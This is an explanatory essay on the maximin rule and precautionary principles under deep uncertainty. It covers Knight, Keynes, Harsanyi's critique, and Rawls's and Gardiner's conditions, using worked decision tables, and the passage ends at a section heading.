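# Maximin and catastrophe-avoidance principles: when the worst case should decide

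## Risk, uncertainty and the maximin rule

The maximin rule is used to choose between options when nobody knows how things will turn out. A person who follows it picks the option whose worst possible outcome is best, regardless of how likely the outcomes are. The rule was most popular among decision theorists between the mid-1940s and the mid-1950s. The philosopher John Rawls revived it in 1971 for a theory of justice, and since then philosophers, lawyers and economists have argued over its use for climate change, nuclear power, genetically modified crops, pandemics and artificial intelligence.

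Few people who favor the maximin rule for catastrophic dangers would apply it everywhere. Ordinary cost-benefit analysis multiplies each harm by its probability, so a one-in-a-million chance of losing a million dollars counts about as much as losing one dollar. Catastrophe-avoidance principles would not use this calculation when the harm would be catastrophic and nobody can say how likely it is, but would leave it in place otherwise. Whether the proposal makes sense depends first on whether such cases exist.

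### When the probabilities are missing

In *Risk, Uncertainty, and Profit* (1921), the American economist Frank Knight complained that people used the word "risk" for two different things, one measurable and one not. He kept "risk" for the measurable kind and called the other "uncertainty". He wanted to explain business profit, which he thought could arise only from uncertainty.

Knight's examples show where a usable probability comes from. Arithmetic gives the chance of throwing a six with a perfect die, and it would be ridiculous to throw the die a few hundred thousand times to find out. Nobody can calculate the chance that a building will burn by arithmetic alone, but an insurer can estimate it by counting fires. A champagne maker who loses a steady share of bottles to bursting enters the loss as a cost, like labour or materials. A manufacturer deciding whether to enlarge his factory has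 no group of sufficiently similar factories, at similar moments, in which to count successes. Knight stressed that he will still arrive at an estimate, and probably at a second estimate of how far to trust it. But that figure only has the form of a probability, and Knight thought it misleading to treat it as an objective one. He also admitted that the differences between real cases are a matter of degree, since nothing is entirely unique.

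Later writers call the manufacturer's predicament Knightian uncertainty or deep uncertainty, meaning that nobody can give reliable probabilities to the outcomes. The legal scholar Cass Sunstein (2024) recounts in *Knightian uncertainty in the regulatory context* that John Maynard Keynes insisted on a similar distinction in the same year as Knight. In his best-known lines on the subject (which Sunstein dates to 1921, but which come from an article of 1937), Keynes contrasted roulette and life expectancy with the prospect of a European war, or the price of copper in twenty years' time. He wrote of the war and the copper price, "We simply do not know." He added that people have to act anyway, so they behave as if they had made a proper calculation. They assume that the future will resemble the present, trust current prices, or copy everybody else, and he expected all of these habits to fail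 when people most needed them.

In *Philosophical Perspectives on Risk*, the philosopher Sven Ove Hansson (2004) thinks that almost every real decision is made under uncertainty, because hardly anyone knows a probability exactly outside textbook cases of dice and coins. Even when experts supply a precise figure, the layperson has to allow for the chance that they are wrong. Sunstein says that pure Knightian uncertainty is "pretty rare", but the two disagree less than it seems, because they define uncertainty differently. Hansson counts a case as uncertain whenever the probabilities are imprecise, while Sunstein's pure case is one where people can list the outcomes but say nothing about their chances. Sunstein calls the cases in between bounded uncertainty. If people know only that a probability lies between 1% and 99%, they are close to the pure case, and if they know it lies between 1.99%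 and 2%, they are for practical purposes dealing with risk. On Hansson's broad definition, almost every decision lacks reliable probabilities, so anyone who wants a special rule for deep uncertainty has to say how much ignorance the rule requires.

### The Bayesian reply

Many economists deny that such a class exists. The Bayesian school of decision theory treats a probability as a degree of belief, and a person can have a degree of belief about anything. Milton Friedman, following the statistician Leonard Savage, rejected Knight's distinction for this reason.

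The economist John Harsanyi (1975), in *Can the Maximin Principle Serve as a Basis for Morality*, used a simple example to argue that people's choices commit them to judgements about probability, even if they never think of a number. Someone is offered a free choice between two bets: $100 if candidate X wins the next election, or $100 if X does not. Refusing both would be silly, since some chance of $100 is better than none. Anyone who takes the bet on X implicitly puts X's chances at one half or more, and anyone who takes the bet against X puts them at one half or less. Varying the prizes can narrow the number down. The example is supported by a mathematical result that if a person's choices obey a few consistency postulates, such as that someone who prefers A to B and B to C also prefers A to C, that person acts exactly as if maximising expected utility on some set of subjective probabilities.

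The result is solid, but it shows only that a consistent person has subjective probabilities, and the Bayesian here also needs them to be well founded. Sunstein borrows an example from the social theorist Jon Elster. One could get a political scientist to name the probability that Norway will be a democracy in the year 3000, but would anyone act on it? Sunstein adds that an observer could infer subjective probabilities from the choices his two Labradors make about cars and strangers, but the dogs still face uncertainty.

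Hansson objects that no human could keep a probability for every statement about the world. People instead treat most of what they believe as simply true, and reopen the question when the stakes rise. Someone who has checked a revolver will say they know it is empty. But if another person then points it at their head and asks whether to pull the trigger, they will say no and start talking about probabilities. Hansson thinks this is rational. A Bayesian can agree about the trigger, since pulling it has no benefit that would justify even a tiny chance of death, but that does not answer Hansson's point about how many probabilities people can keep track of.

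Knight's work offers less support for maximin than the term "Knightian uncertainty" suggests. Knight wrote that when someone faces a single case in isolation, it makes no practical difference whether the uncertainty is measurable. He doubted that sensible people often see their decisions in isolation, but he made an exception for decisions that put a person's whole fortune or life at stake. A catastrophe looks very much like that exception. So the claim that deep uncertainty calls for its own rule, particularly in catastrophic cases, needs an argument that Knight did not supply.

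### One table and three rules

Decision theorists lay out a choice as a table, with a row for each option and a column for each state of the world (a way the facts might turn out). Suppose a government can deploy a new technology or hold it back. The technology is either safe or catastrophic, and the only way to find out which is to deploy it. The numbers are invented and stand for utility, a measure of how good or bad an outcome is, all things considered.

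| | The technology is safe | The technology is catastrophic |
|---|---|---|
| Deploy | +100 | −1,000 |
| Hold | +20 | +20 |

Under maximin, the government holds, because the worst outcome of holding (+20) is better than the worst outcome of deploying (−1,000).

Under minimax regret, a decision-maker chooses the option whose largest possible regret is smallest. Regret is the gap between an option's payoff and the best payoff available in the same state of the world. If the technology is safe, deploying is best, so holding has a regret of 100 − 20 = 80 and deploying has none. If it is catastrophic, holding is best, so deploying has a regret of 20 − (−1,000) = 1,020 and holding has none. The largest regret is 80 for holding and 1,020 for deploying, so the government again holds.

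The two rules agree here only because of the payoffs chosen. If the payoff of a safe deployment rises from +100 to +2,000, the maximum regret from holding becomes 1,980, which exceeds the 1,020 from deploying. A government that minimises its maximum regret would then deploy. Under maximin it would still hold, however high that payoff was, because raising it does not change the worst case of either option.

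Expected utility needs a probability. It is the value of an option's outcomes averaged by their probabilities, and the rule is to choose the option with the highest average. Write *p* for the chance of catastrophe. Deploying is then worth

100 × (1 − *p*) − 1,000 × *p* = 100 − 1,100*p*,

and holding is worth 20. Deploying comes out ahead when 100 − 1,100*p* is more than 20, which means when *p* is below 80/1,100, or about 7.3%. Somebody who puts the danger at 5% values deployment at 45 and goes ahead. Somebody who puts it at 10% values it at −10 and holds. Both are perfectly consistent by Bayesian standards, and if neither figure rests on anything, the decision rests on nothing either. The exact figure does not always matter, though. If everyone who has studied the technology puts the danger somewhere under 1%, or somewhere over 20%, the choice is the same throughout. The hard cases are those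 where defensible estimates fall on both sides of 7.3% (there are rules for choosing with a whole set of probabilities, too).

One old approach is the principle of insufficient reason, which treats all possibilities as equally likely when there is no information about their probabilities. In the table, this gives deployment an expected value of −450. Sunstein calls the principle essentially arbitrary, and in this example the result does depend on how the possibilities are divided. If the government splits "safe" into thirteen varieties, each worth +100, the chance of catastrophe drops to one in fourteen, or 7.1%, and deployment becomes the better choice even though the government has learned nothing new.

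### Why almost nobody defends maximin as a general rule

Harsanyi's article against Rawls contains the standard example of maximin going wrong. A person living in New York is offered a tedious, badly paid job there and an interesting, well-paid one in Chicago, but must fly to Chicago to take up the second job in time. Dying in a plane crash is worse than having a poor job, so under maximin the person must stay in New York, however good the Chicago job and however safe the plane. By the same reasoning, nobody could ever cross a street or drive over a bridge, and Harsanyi remarks that anyone who really lived this way would soon end up in a mental institution.

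He thinks the problem is that maximin lacks continuity. A follower of maximin makes the same choice whether the chance of a crash is one in a thousand or one in a billion, but reverses it if the chance falls to zero. Such a small change in the facts should not reverse a decision when larger changes have no effect.

The example depends on Harsanyi's passing assumption that the person has no chance of dying in New York. Without it, the worst outcome is death either way, so maximin cannot choose between the options. (A variant called leximin breaks such ties by comparing the second-worst outcomes.) Maximin is still hard to defend, because a table that includes every possible disaster will have one in every row, and anyone who leaves some out is already judging which are too unlikely to count.

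Harsanyi also uses the Bayesian argument against maximin. He says that anyone who follows the rule acts as if the worst outcome had a probability of one, or nearly one. A single decision to hold does not show this, since it is consistent with any probability of catastrophe from 7.3% upwards. But a follower of maximin holds however large the payoff of a safe deployment becomes. Expected utility favours holding at a payoff of +1,000 only if the chance of catastrophe is above 49%, and at +100,000 only if it is above about 99%. Harsanyi adds that never having written down a probability does not excuse a foolish decision.

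A related objection, common among economists, is that only somebody with infinite aversion to risk would choose by maximin. Sunstein rejects it. He would say that both arguments treat the choice as a bet at some odds, when by stipulation no odds are available. That seems right as far as it goes, but it also limits what the Chicago example can prove. Airlines have flown so many flights that the danger of a crash is clearly risk in Knight's sense. The example refutes maximin as a rule for all decisions, but someone who wanted the rule only for deep uncertainty could accept the example and still choose to fly.

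But maximin also has a problem under deep uncertainty. Sunstein imagines a new technology that, compared with a ban, would bring net benefits of $2 billion a year at best and a net loss of $10 million at worst, with no way to say how likely either is. Under maximin, the regulator bans it. If the country would barely notice a $10 million loss, the ban is very odd, and the sizes of the payoffs are enough to show this without any probabilities. Maximin considers only the worst payoff of each option, so it rejects an option that could lose $10 million just as it rejects one that could cause human extinction, provided that the alternative has a slightly better worst case.

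Harsanyi agreed with Rawls that maximin sometimes leads to reasonable decisions, but thought this happens only where expected utility would have led to the same choice or one nearly as good. By that standard, maximin is reasonable in the deploy/hold table when the chance of catastrophe is above 7.3% or just below it. If a defensible probability is always available, maximin is at best a shortcut that needs checking against the expected utility calculation. If some cases have no such probability, the check can't be made there, and a defence of maximin has to draw on what people can still know, such as how bad the worst case is and how much they give up to avoid it. Rawls did not claim that the rule held generally, and he named three conditions under which he thought it made sense.

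## Checking Gardiner's conditions for using maximin

Rawls (1999), in *A Theory of Justice* (first published in 1971), calls maximin an "unusual rule" that becomes plausible in situations with three features. He took the list of features from the economist William Fellner. In 2006 the philosopher Stephen Gardiner made the three features into conditions for a precautionary principle in environmental policy and added a fourth. Anyone who wants to use maximin only in special cases can use Gardiner's list to check whether a case qualifies.

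### Rawls's three conditions

Rawls asks which principles of justice people would agree to if nobody could tailor them to their own advantage. He imagines people in an "original position", choosing from behind a "veil of ignorance" that hides each person's talents, wealth and place in society. He argues that they would choose two principles. The first gives everybody the same basic liberties and takes priority over the second. The second requires fair equality of opportunity and includes the "difference principle", which allows inequalities of wealth and power only if they also benefit the worst off. The main rival is the principle of average utility, under which society should be arranged to maximize average well-being.

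Rawls says his two principles are what a person would choose if an enemy were going to assign their place in society. But he doesn't want the people in the original position to believe in such an enemy, because having no information is different from having false information. So he needs another reason for them to be this cautious, and the three conditions are meant to supply it.

1. **The chooser has good reason to distrust estimates of probability.** Rawls grants that the most natural rule is to compute the expected gain of each option, so anyone who ignores probabilities needs an excuse. The excuse is that knowledge of them is "impossible, or at best extremely insecure". In the original position the veil removes all basis for judging how likely any kind of society is. Rawls adds that the choice has to seem reasonable to other people, particularly descendants, and that this is a further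 reason to be sceptical of shaky calculations.
2. **The chooser cares very little for gains above the minimum that maximin guarantees.** Rawls argues that his two principles guarantee a satisfactory minimum, and that people who put their basic liberties first have no wish to gamble them for more money.
3. **The rejected options have outcomes that one can hardly accept.** Some people have held that the utility principle could justify slavery, or at least serious violations of liberty, if others gained enough from it. Rawls does not try to show that it would. He uses the claim to illustrate the sort of outcome that people in the original position could not risk.

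The first condition explains why someone would ignore probabilities, and the second explains why they would ignore the good outcomes. The third explains why the worst outcome matters so much. Rawls says that the conditions work best together, and that the ideal case for maximin meets all three to the highest degree.

His own examples show how much depends on them. One is a table of gains and losses in hundreds of dollars:

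| | Circumstance 1 | Circumstance 2 | Circumstance 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decision 1 | −7 | 8 | 12 |
| Decision 2 | −8 | 7 | 14 |
| Decision 3 | −5 | 6 | 8 |

Under maximin a person takes the third decision, which can lose at most $500. Rawls only wanted to explain the rule here. By his own conditions, most people would have little reason to follow it, because they could bear a loss of $700 and would care about the extra $400 or $600 available in the third circumstance.

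Rawls's other example is a series of choices in which one option yields either 0 or *n*, and the other yields either 1/*n* or 1. When *n* is 1,000, a follower of maximin gives up a possible 1,000 to be sure of a thousandth. Rawls admits that this becomes irrational as *n* grows. He mentions the example because his difference principle seems to have the same problem, since whether the rich may gain a billion dollars could depend on whether the poor gain or lose a penny. He replies that such cases would not arise in a society that also had equal liberties and fair opportunity. An environmental regulator can't give this reply, because the payoffs of a new pesticide depend on chemistry and biology, and having just institutions doesn't keep them within a reasonable range. The regulator has to exclude such cases with the second condition instead, since someone who gives up a possible 1,000 for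 a thousandth plainly cares about the gains.

### Gardiner's precautionary principle

Treaties and declarations have stated the precautionary principle in many ways, and critics say that it is either empty or extreme. Clarke (2009), in *New Technologies, Common Sense and the Paradoxical Precautionary Principle*, gives an example of each. Under the 1992 Rio Declaration, states should not use a lack of full scientific certainty as a reason to postpone cost-effective measures against serious or irreversible damage. Clarke thinks this adds nothing to cost-benefit analysis except a warning not to leave out dangers that science has not yet proved. The extreme example is a declaration from the 1994 "Seas at Risk" conference. According to it, even a small doubt about safety is enough to stop an activity if the worst case is serious enough.

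The problem with the 1994 version is that precautions are activities too. Clarke takes an example from the philosopher Neil Manson, in which the United States is deciding whether to cut its carbon emissions under the Kyoto Protocol. Cutting emissions might conceivably cause a depression, then chaos, and eventually a dictatorship. The 1994 version would then forbid both cutting emissions and not cutting them, because there are small doubts about the safety of each.

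In *A Core Precautionary Principle*, Gardiner tries to avoid both faults. He keeps Rawls's three conditions and adds a fourth, that the outcomes considered must be realistic. When all four hold, precaution means choosing by maximin; otherwise the principle does not apply.

Gardiner's principle answers the charge of emptiness because it picks out an option. A government following it chooses the option with the best worst case, without weighing costs and benefits. The Rio wording only rules out one excuse for delay and leaves that weighing unchanged.

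The charge that maximin is extreme has two answers. First, a government that follows maximin compares the worst case of cutting emissions with the worst case of not cutting them and chooses the option whose worst case is less terrible, so the rule cannot forbid both. Clarke agrees that this removes the paradox, but he notes that people may be unable to agree on which of two worst cases is worse, such as extreme global warming and extreme famine, and then maximin gives no answer. Second, Gardiner's conditions rule out using maximin for most decisions. Harsanyi's flight to Chicago, for example, fails the first two conditions.

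Gardiner adds the fourth condition because the first three would still count catastrophes that somebody has merely imagined. Manson compares the problem to an objection to Pascal's wager. Pascal argued that people should believe in God however unlikely God's existence is, because they might gain heaven and would lose little. The objection is that Thor might exist instead, and might admit only people who believe in Thor and no other god. Someone who acts on bare possibilities therefore gets contradictory advice. Likewise, an opponent of any precaution can always think of a disaster that the precaution might cause. According to Clarke, Gardiner admits that he has not found a principled way to separate realistic outcomes from unrealistic ones, so the principle depends on a standard of credibility that has to come from somewhere else.

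Gardiner argues for the principle by showing that it fits cases where people already agree that precaution is right. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Precautionary Principles*, his everyday example is buying insurance, and his main environmental example is climate change. He thinks people disagree about climate policy because they disagree about whether the conditions hold, for instance about which outcomes are unacceptable. If so, the principle itself would be common ground between them.

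I̶nsurance is a weaker example than it looks.

A householder who buys fire insurance pays a small premium to avoid ruin, which fits the second and third conditions. Whether the first is met is doubtful, because fire is a measurable risk and people would presumably still buy insurance if they knew the odds. *Philosophical foundations for worst-case arguments* (2023) offers a possible explanation. It defends risk-avoidance as a better foundation for both the difference principle and the precautionary principle than ambiguity aversion, a preference for known probabilities over unknown ones. Someone who is risk-avoidant gives bad outcomes extra weight even when the probabilities are known. If that is the right foundation, missing probabilities matter less to precaution than Rawls and Gardiner thought. But maximin considers only the worst case, and a person who did that while knowing that its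 chance was one in a billion would be making the Chicago mistake, so full maximin still needs the first condition.

### Testing each condition on the deploy/hold table

In the deploy/hold table, deploying pays +100 or −1,000, and holding pays +20 either way. Write *G* for the gain that the government gives up by holding if the technology is safe (80), and *L* for how much worse a catastrophic deployment is than holding (1,020). If *p* is the chance of catastrophe, deploying has the higher expected utility when *G*(1 − *p*) is more than *Lp*, which means when

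*p* < *G* / (*G* + *L*).

The original payoffs give the familiar 7.3%. Here is what happens when one payoff changes at a time:

| Change to the payoffs | Choice under maximin | Deploying has the higher expected utility if the chance of catastrophe is below |
|---|---|---|
| None | Hold | 7.3% |
| A safe deployment pays +21 | Hold | 0.1% |
| A safe deployment pays +2,000 | Hold | 66% |
| A catastrophic deployment pays −50 | Hold | 53% |
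| Holding pays −900 either way | Hold | 91% |

Maximin gives the same answer in every row, so it takes the conditions to distinguish the sensible cases from the silly ones.

We can test the first condition by keeping the payoffs fixed and changing what the government knows. If experience with similar technologies puts the chance of catastrophe between 1% and 3%, deployment is worth between 67 and 89, well above the 20 from holding, and the condition no longer supports maximin. If defensible estimates run from 0.1% to 50%, the value of deployment runs from about 99 down to −450, and the condition clearly holds. A range of 5% to 10% is harder to classify. It includes the break-even point, so expected utility doesn't settle the matter, but such a narrow range is hard to call "extremely insecure". The choice of rule also matters less there, since the wrong option loses at most 30 units of expected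 utility.

The government can also know too little to use maximin. It must be able to list and rank the possible outcomes, and if holding might lead to disasters nobody has thought of, the +20 is not guaranteed. Rawls saw this problem in the original position, where people cannot even list the possible circumstances. He therefore claimed only "a relation to the maximin rule" for his two principles.

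Two rows of the table fail the second condition. If a safe deployment is worth +2,000, perhaps because the technology would end a major disease, the government gives up 1,980 by holding and can hardly claim to care little about that loss. If holding has a value of −900, perhaps because a famine continues that the technology might have ended, maximin still favours holding, since −900 is better than −1,000, but the outcome it guarantees is dreadful. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy makes the general point that the guaranteed minimum has to be acceptable to the people deciding.

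The third condition fails when a catastrophic deployment has a payoff of only −50. The "catastrophe" is then a setback the country can absorb, like the $10 million loss in Sunstein's example, so a guarantee against it is worth little.

The fourth condition, realism, requires that evidence or theory support the catastrophe in the second column. If neither does, the government should delete the column, and deploying wins by 100 to 20. If it keeps one unsupported column, it has to keep all of them, and maximin's choice then depends on which disasters people imagine. For example, somebody could add a column in which holding leads to −5,000 because of an invasion that only the new technology could have repelled. The worst case of holding would then be worse than the worst case of deploying, and maximin would switch to deploying.

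### What "caring little" means

The second condition is the hardest to interpret, because the payoffs in the table are utilities and should already reflect how much the government cares about each outcome. The condition could mean that *G* must be small compared with *L*. It could also mean that some outcomes are so bad that no gain could make up for the risk of them, a reading the encyclopedia credits to the economist Jonathan Aldred. People might then value the gains highly and still refuse to risk the catastrophe for them.

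Rawls's critics have complained about the same vagueness. In *A Satisfactory Minimum Conception of Justice*, Kaufman (2013) lists several of their charges, including that Rawls never says precisely what the satisfactory minimum is and that he makes unrealistic assumptions about diminishing marginal value (roughly, that people with enough get very little from having more). Kaufman replies that the critics misidentify the minimum. He says it is not a minimum level of primary goods (Rawls's term for things such as rights, opportunities and income that people want whatever else they want), and the difference principle does not supply it.

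Rawls's text suggests that security of the basic liberties is a large part of the guaranteed minimum, since he says that people in the original position would not jeopardise that minimum for greater economic and social advantages. This makes it easier to believe the condition that people care little for gains above the minimum. The condition can hold even if people always want more money, as long as they already have something they would not risk to get it. For a government, this might be a working food supply or a habitable climate.

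In an example from the encyclopedia, one option yields 7 or 6 and another yields 15 or 5. A person using maximin takes the first, giving up a possible extra 8 to improve the worst case by 1. That looks excessively cautious unless some important threshold lies between 5 and 6. A satisfactory minimum would be such a threshold, and a government that appeals to one should be able to say where it is.

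### Whether other rules would agree anyway

If the second condition is so demanding, maximin may be unnecessary once that condition holds. In the deploy/hold table, the largest regret from holding is *G* and the largest regret from deploying is *L*, so minimax regret favours holding whenever *G* is smaller than *L*. When a safe deployment is worth only +21, expected utility also favours holding unless a government puts the chance of catastrophe below 0.1%, and the fourth condition has already excluded far-fetched catastrophes. Gardiner's conditions seem to pick out exactly the cases in which Harsanyi was already willing to call maximin reasonable.

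A defender of Gardiner can say that a government with no reliable probabilities can't show that the chance is above 0.1% either. Calling an outcome "realistic" doesn't assign it a probability, and with maximin the government can make a decision and explain it to the public without inventing one. This is a good reply, but it makes maximin a modest rule, useful when the right decision barely depends on the missing probability.

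Aldred's reading supports a bolder reply. If no gain can compensate for the catastrophe, the break-even probability falls to zero, and maximin does conflict with any calculation that assigns disaster a finite disvalue. But Harsanyi's continuity objection then applies again. The government would have to refuse a large benefit because of a one-in-a-billion chance of catastrophe, unless the realism condition excluded that chance, and Gardiner has no precise account of that condition. The modest version seems easier to defend.

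There are cases where the rules disagree, and they are instructive. Hansson describes a lake that seems to be dying for reasons nobody fully understands. The authorities can add iron acetate, which would do some harm to land animals that drink the water, or do nothing. Scientists hold three opinions about what would happen. Hansson scores the death of the lake at −12 and the harm to the animals at −5:

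| | The treatment saves the lake | The lake recovers by itself | The lake dies regardless |
|---|---|---|---|
| Add iron acetate | −5 | −5 | −17 |
| Do nothing | −12 | 0 | −12 |

The authorities do nothing under maximin, because the worst outcome of doing nothing is −12, against −17 for treating the lake. They treat the lake under minimax regret, because their largest regret is then 5, against 7 for doing nothing. Hansson sides with maximin because he takes precaution to mean avoiding the worst case. But Gardiner's conditions give maximin no support here. It guarantees only a dead lake and no further harm, and people who want to save the lake care a great deal about doing better than that.

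The same is true of any two-option choice in which one option has a fixed payoff, as in the deploy/hold table. Maximin and minimax regret disagree there only if *G* is larger than *L*, which means the government gives up more by holding than it could lose by deploying. In that case, the government cannot be said to care little about the gains.

### How many cases are left

Clarke's main objection is that Gardiner's principle applies to far fewer cases than those in which people invoke precaution, mainly because of the second condition. His example is genetically modified crops. Supporters say the crops could give humanity a secure food supply. Opponents answer that this is unlikely and that the dangers are greater than supporters admit, but they don't say a secure food supply is unimportant.

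Gardiner anticipated the example. According to Clarke, Gardiner replies that opponents are disputing the second condition when they argue that the crops won't deliver food security, or that other methods could. Clarke finds this highly implausible. He thinks opponents go to such lengths to rebut the promise of food security because they care a great deal about it.

Each of them seems to be right about one of the opponents' two arguments. Rawls's condition concerns gains above the guaranteed minimum, and someone can care very much about food while expecting little extra from the crops. If other methods would secure the food supply anyway, holding the crops back still gives most of the benefit. In the table, the payoff of holding rises from +20 towards +100 and *G* shrinks, so this argument does bear on the second condition. But the argument that the crops probably won't deliver relies on a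 judgement of probability, and under the first condition such judgements are unreliable. Opponents who make it are doing ordinary cost-benefit reasoning and reaching a pessimistic answer.

Clarke is right that the principle is narrow, but this is a defect only if the principle was supposed to justify everything campaigners have asked for in the name of precaution. Someone who thinks ordinary cost-benefit analysis should govern most decisions will expect few exceptions. Still, because the principle is narrow, nobody can cite Gardiner in support of a ban without first showing that little would be lost by it.

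Climate change is a more serious test, since Gardiner counts it among the cases his principle fits best. The United Nations Framework Convention on Climate Change urges a precautionary approach, and Bognar (2011), in *Can the Maximin Principle Serve as a Basis for Climate Change Policy?*, grants that precautions against the worst cases are sensible. It is less clear that maximin can be the basis for these precautions, for at least two reasons.

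In Manson's story, emission cuts end in dictatorship. If the story is realistic, the guaranteed minimum may be unacceptable too. A defender of maximin would have to argue that it is far-fetched, which again makes the defence depend on the fourth condition.

The other reason is that governments decide how far to cut emissions as well as whether to cut them. Under maximin, any further cut that makes the worst case slightly less bad is worth making, whatever it costs. This is Rawls's problem of the billion dollars and the penny again. The second condition may hold for the first cuts, if people give up little that they value to make them, but fail for much deeper ones. So maximin could support acting on climate change and still be the wrong rule for deciding how much to do.

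Thalos (2009), in *There is no core to precaution*, rejects Gardiner's whole project, arguing that no single decision rule or formula can capture precaution. Gardiner claims that his principle tracks people's intuitions about the central cases of precaution. Thalos replies that a handful of practices from navigation together do this better. Thalos adds that no one can rank these practices from weak to strong, which Gardiner would need to do to place his principle in the middle of the scale.

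Navigation would be a good source of counterexamples because a captain in fog can slow down, post a lookout or give the rocks a wider berth, and none of these involves comparing the worst outcomes of a fixed list of options. Slowing down mostly gives the captain time to learn more. The deploy/hold table leaves out that possibility by assuming that only deployment can reveal whether the technology is safe.

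If other practices fit the same cases as well or better, Gardiner's argument from intuitions does not show that maximin is the core of precaution. But he can still make the weaker claim that the four conditions together are enough to make maximin reasonable, even if precaution often takes other forms. A government that can slow down and learn more should probably do that before it asks whether the conditions hold.

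## Deciding which worst cases are credible

A government that follows maximin can stop an absurd outcome from deciding the matter only by leaving it out of the table. Suppose somebody objects to holding the new technology back because an undetected comet may be heading for Earth, and only the technology could deflect it. Somebody else objects to deploying it because hostile aliens might notice. The deploy/hold table then gains two columns:

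| | The technology is safe | The technology is catastrophic | A comet is coming | Aliens would notice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deploy | +100 | −1,000 | +100 | −6,000 |
| Hold | +20 | +20 | −5,000 | +20 |

Under maximin, adding the comet to the possible outcomes makes the government switch from holding to deploying, just as the imagined invasion did. Adding the aliens lowers the worst case of deploying to −6,000, so the government switches back to holding, and a worse imagined outcome of holding would reverse the choice again. Expected utility hardly changes, since a one-in-a-billion chance of the comet lowers the value of holding by about 0.000005. Maximin can't make such a small adjustment because it counts an outcome either in full or not at all.

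Gardiner meant his realism condition to keep such stories out, but he left open how to tell a realistic outcome from an unrealistic one.

### Why mere possibility is too weak

The standard argument that a merely possible catastrophe is not enough to justify precaution comes from a 2002 article by Manson. Turner and Hartzell (2004) explain in *The Lack of Clarity in the Precautionary Principle* that Manson divides every version of the precautionary principle into a damage condition, a knowledge condition and a remedy. The knowledge condition specifies how much people must know about the link between an activity and the damage. His "catastrophe principle" combines catastrophic damage with the weakest possible knowledge condition, so it requires a remedy if, for all anyone knows, the activity could cause a catastrophe.

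Manson objects that, for all anyone knows, the remedy could also cause a catastrophe, so the principle forbids what it demands. In his example, as Rendall (2017) retells it in *Pascalian Wagering and Catastrophic Risk*, emission cuts lead to global nuclear war. A defender could require that a remedy carry no possible catastrophe of its own, but then no remedy would qualify.

Turner and Hartzell accept this argument, but only against the weakest knowledge condition. A principle that requires some preliminary evidence of harm can escape it. They warn against requiring too much evidence, because the more a principle requires, the fewer uncertain cases it covers, and people introduced the principle to deal with uncertainty. Requiring too little creates a practical problem, because a regulator who knows almost nothing about the causes of a danger can't tell which precaution would work. Turner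 and Hartzell doubt that any precise version of the principle is also plausible. Their argument shows that the standard has to lie somewhere in the wide range between bare possibility and scientific proof.

Hansson (1997), in *The Limits of Precaution*, reaches a similar conclusion about maximin. He finds that its users have to exclude remote scenarios and that it is difficult to draw the line in a principled way. He also concludes that precaution has to be symmetrical, which means holding the possible catastrophes on each side of a decision to the same standard. This doesn't settle where to draw the line, but it rules out a common form of cheating, in which people demand strong evidence for the other side's catastrophe and very little for their own.

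### Four tests of credibility

The most permissive serious test is consistency with background knowledge. It admits any scenario that does not contradict what scientists already know, so it excludes, for instance, a factory accident that releases more energy than the factory contains. The test appeals to people who want to avoid probabilities, because it needs none. It works best in physics, where established laws rule out many scenarios. No law of economics or politics rules out a depression that ends in nuclear war, so Manson's story passes the test, and most of his problem remains unsolved.

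A stricter test requires a known mechanism that makes one option more dangerous than another. Rendall thinks that for most actions people have no more reason to fear acting than abstaining. Climate change is different, he says, because it has a "well-theorized causal mechanism", and both theory and evidence indicate that higher concentrations of greenhouse gases are more dangerous than lower ones. He puts thermonuclear war in the same small group of threats. Emission cuts could conceivably lead to war, but so could unchecked warming, and nobody has a good theory of why the cuts would be more dangerous.

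However, the mechanism test can exclude too much. Nobody fully understands why Hansson's lake is dying, but the authorities would be foolish to call its death unrealistic. Rendall admits that people can construct theoretically possible stories of doom for many actions. He uses probabilities to deal with them, since the loss of humanity would be enormous but finite, and a small enough chance of it need not dominate every decision.

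In *Climate Uncertainty, Real Possibilities and the Precautionary Principle*, Hopster (2021) proposes that precaution should respond only to "real possibilities", meaning prospects that pass a minimum threshold of evidence. Many defenders of precaution say that the worse the feared outcome, the less evidence is needed to justify precaution. Hopster agrees, but only once the scenario has passed the threshold. Fears that 5G telephone networks will cause terrible damage to health seem to have no credible scientific basis, so the size of the imagined damage does not matter. Opponents of reflecting sunlight to cool the planet must first show good grounds for expecting a catastrophe. If they can, limited evidence is enough to hold the technology back. Hopster thinks the collapse of the West Antarctic marine ice sheet passes the threshold. It could eventually raise sea levels by about 3.3 metres,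 although scientists are very unsure about the timing.

Hopster suggests judging a scenario by how well its mechanism is understood, whether independent lines of evidence support it, whether experts agree, whether it has historical precedents, and whether the system is the kind that produces surprises. A scenario that is weak on one of these can make up for it on another, so the dying lake could pass because scientists can observe its decline. This flexibility means that two careful people can apply the same criteria and disagree. Hopster says that philosophers still need to make the guidelines more rigorous, so Hansson's complaint about the missing line still applies.

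Carter and Peterson, in *On the Epistemology of the Precautionary Principle*, argue that any such threshold needs two levels, one for how likely the activity is to cause the damage and one for how far to trust that estimate. Suppose experts put the chance that a substance will give somebody cancer at one in a billion. Regulators usually ignore risks this small, a practice risk analysts call the de minimis principle. But if there is only a 1% chance that the experts' estimate is correct, Carter and Peterson say it would be ridiculous to ignore the substance. Their condition therefore excludes a danger only when it is unlikely and there is good evidence that it is unlikely.

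They then find that there is no satisfactory way to combine the two levels. Multiplying them gives 0.01 × 10⁻⁹ = 10⁻¹¹, so the substance looks safer the less anyone trusts the estimate. With a separate threshold for each level, a substance could fail because confidence in its safety is slightly too low, even though it is far less dangerous than another that passes.

Hopster answers that multiplying is correct if everyone has one fixed worst case in mind. If the evidence that the North Sea could rise by two metres this century turns out to be shaky, there is less reason to prepare for a rise of two metres. That is right for evidence of danger, but the cancer estimate is evidence of safety, and doubting it should make people more worried. The multiplication leaves out half of the calculation. If *r* is the chance that the estimate is correct, the overall chance of harm is

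*r* × (chance of harm if the estimate is correct) + (1 − *r*) × (chance of harm if it is wrong).

The figure of 10⁻¹¹ covers only the case where the experts are right. Suppose the chance of cancer is one in a thousand if they are wrong. That case adds 0.99 × 0.001, so the overall chance is also about one in a thousand, a million times the experts' estimate. This resolves the puzzle in principle, but it requires knowing how dangerous the substance would be if the experts were wrong, which may be unknown under deep uncertainty.

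Carter and Peterson also ask whose view of the damage should count if worse outcomes require less evidence to be taken seriously. A regulator may think the extinction of an Alaskan salmon species is severe, while a construction company that wants to build there does not. This disagreement should matter less for the worst catastrophes, since few people would deny that the end of humanity is severe.

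### Whether probability comes back in

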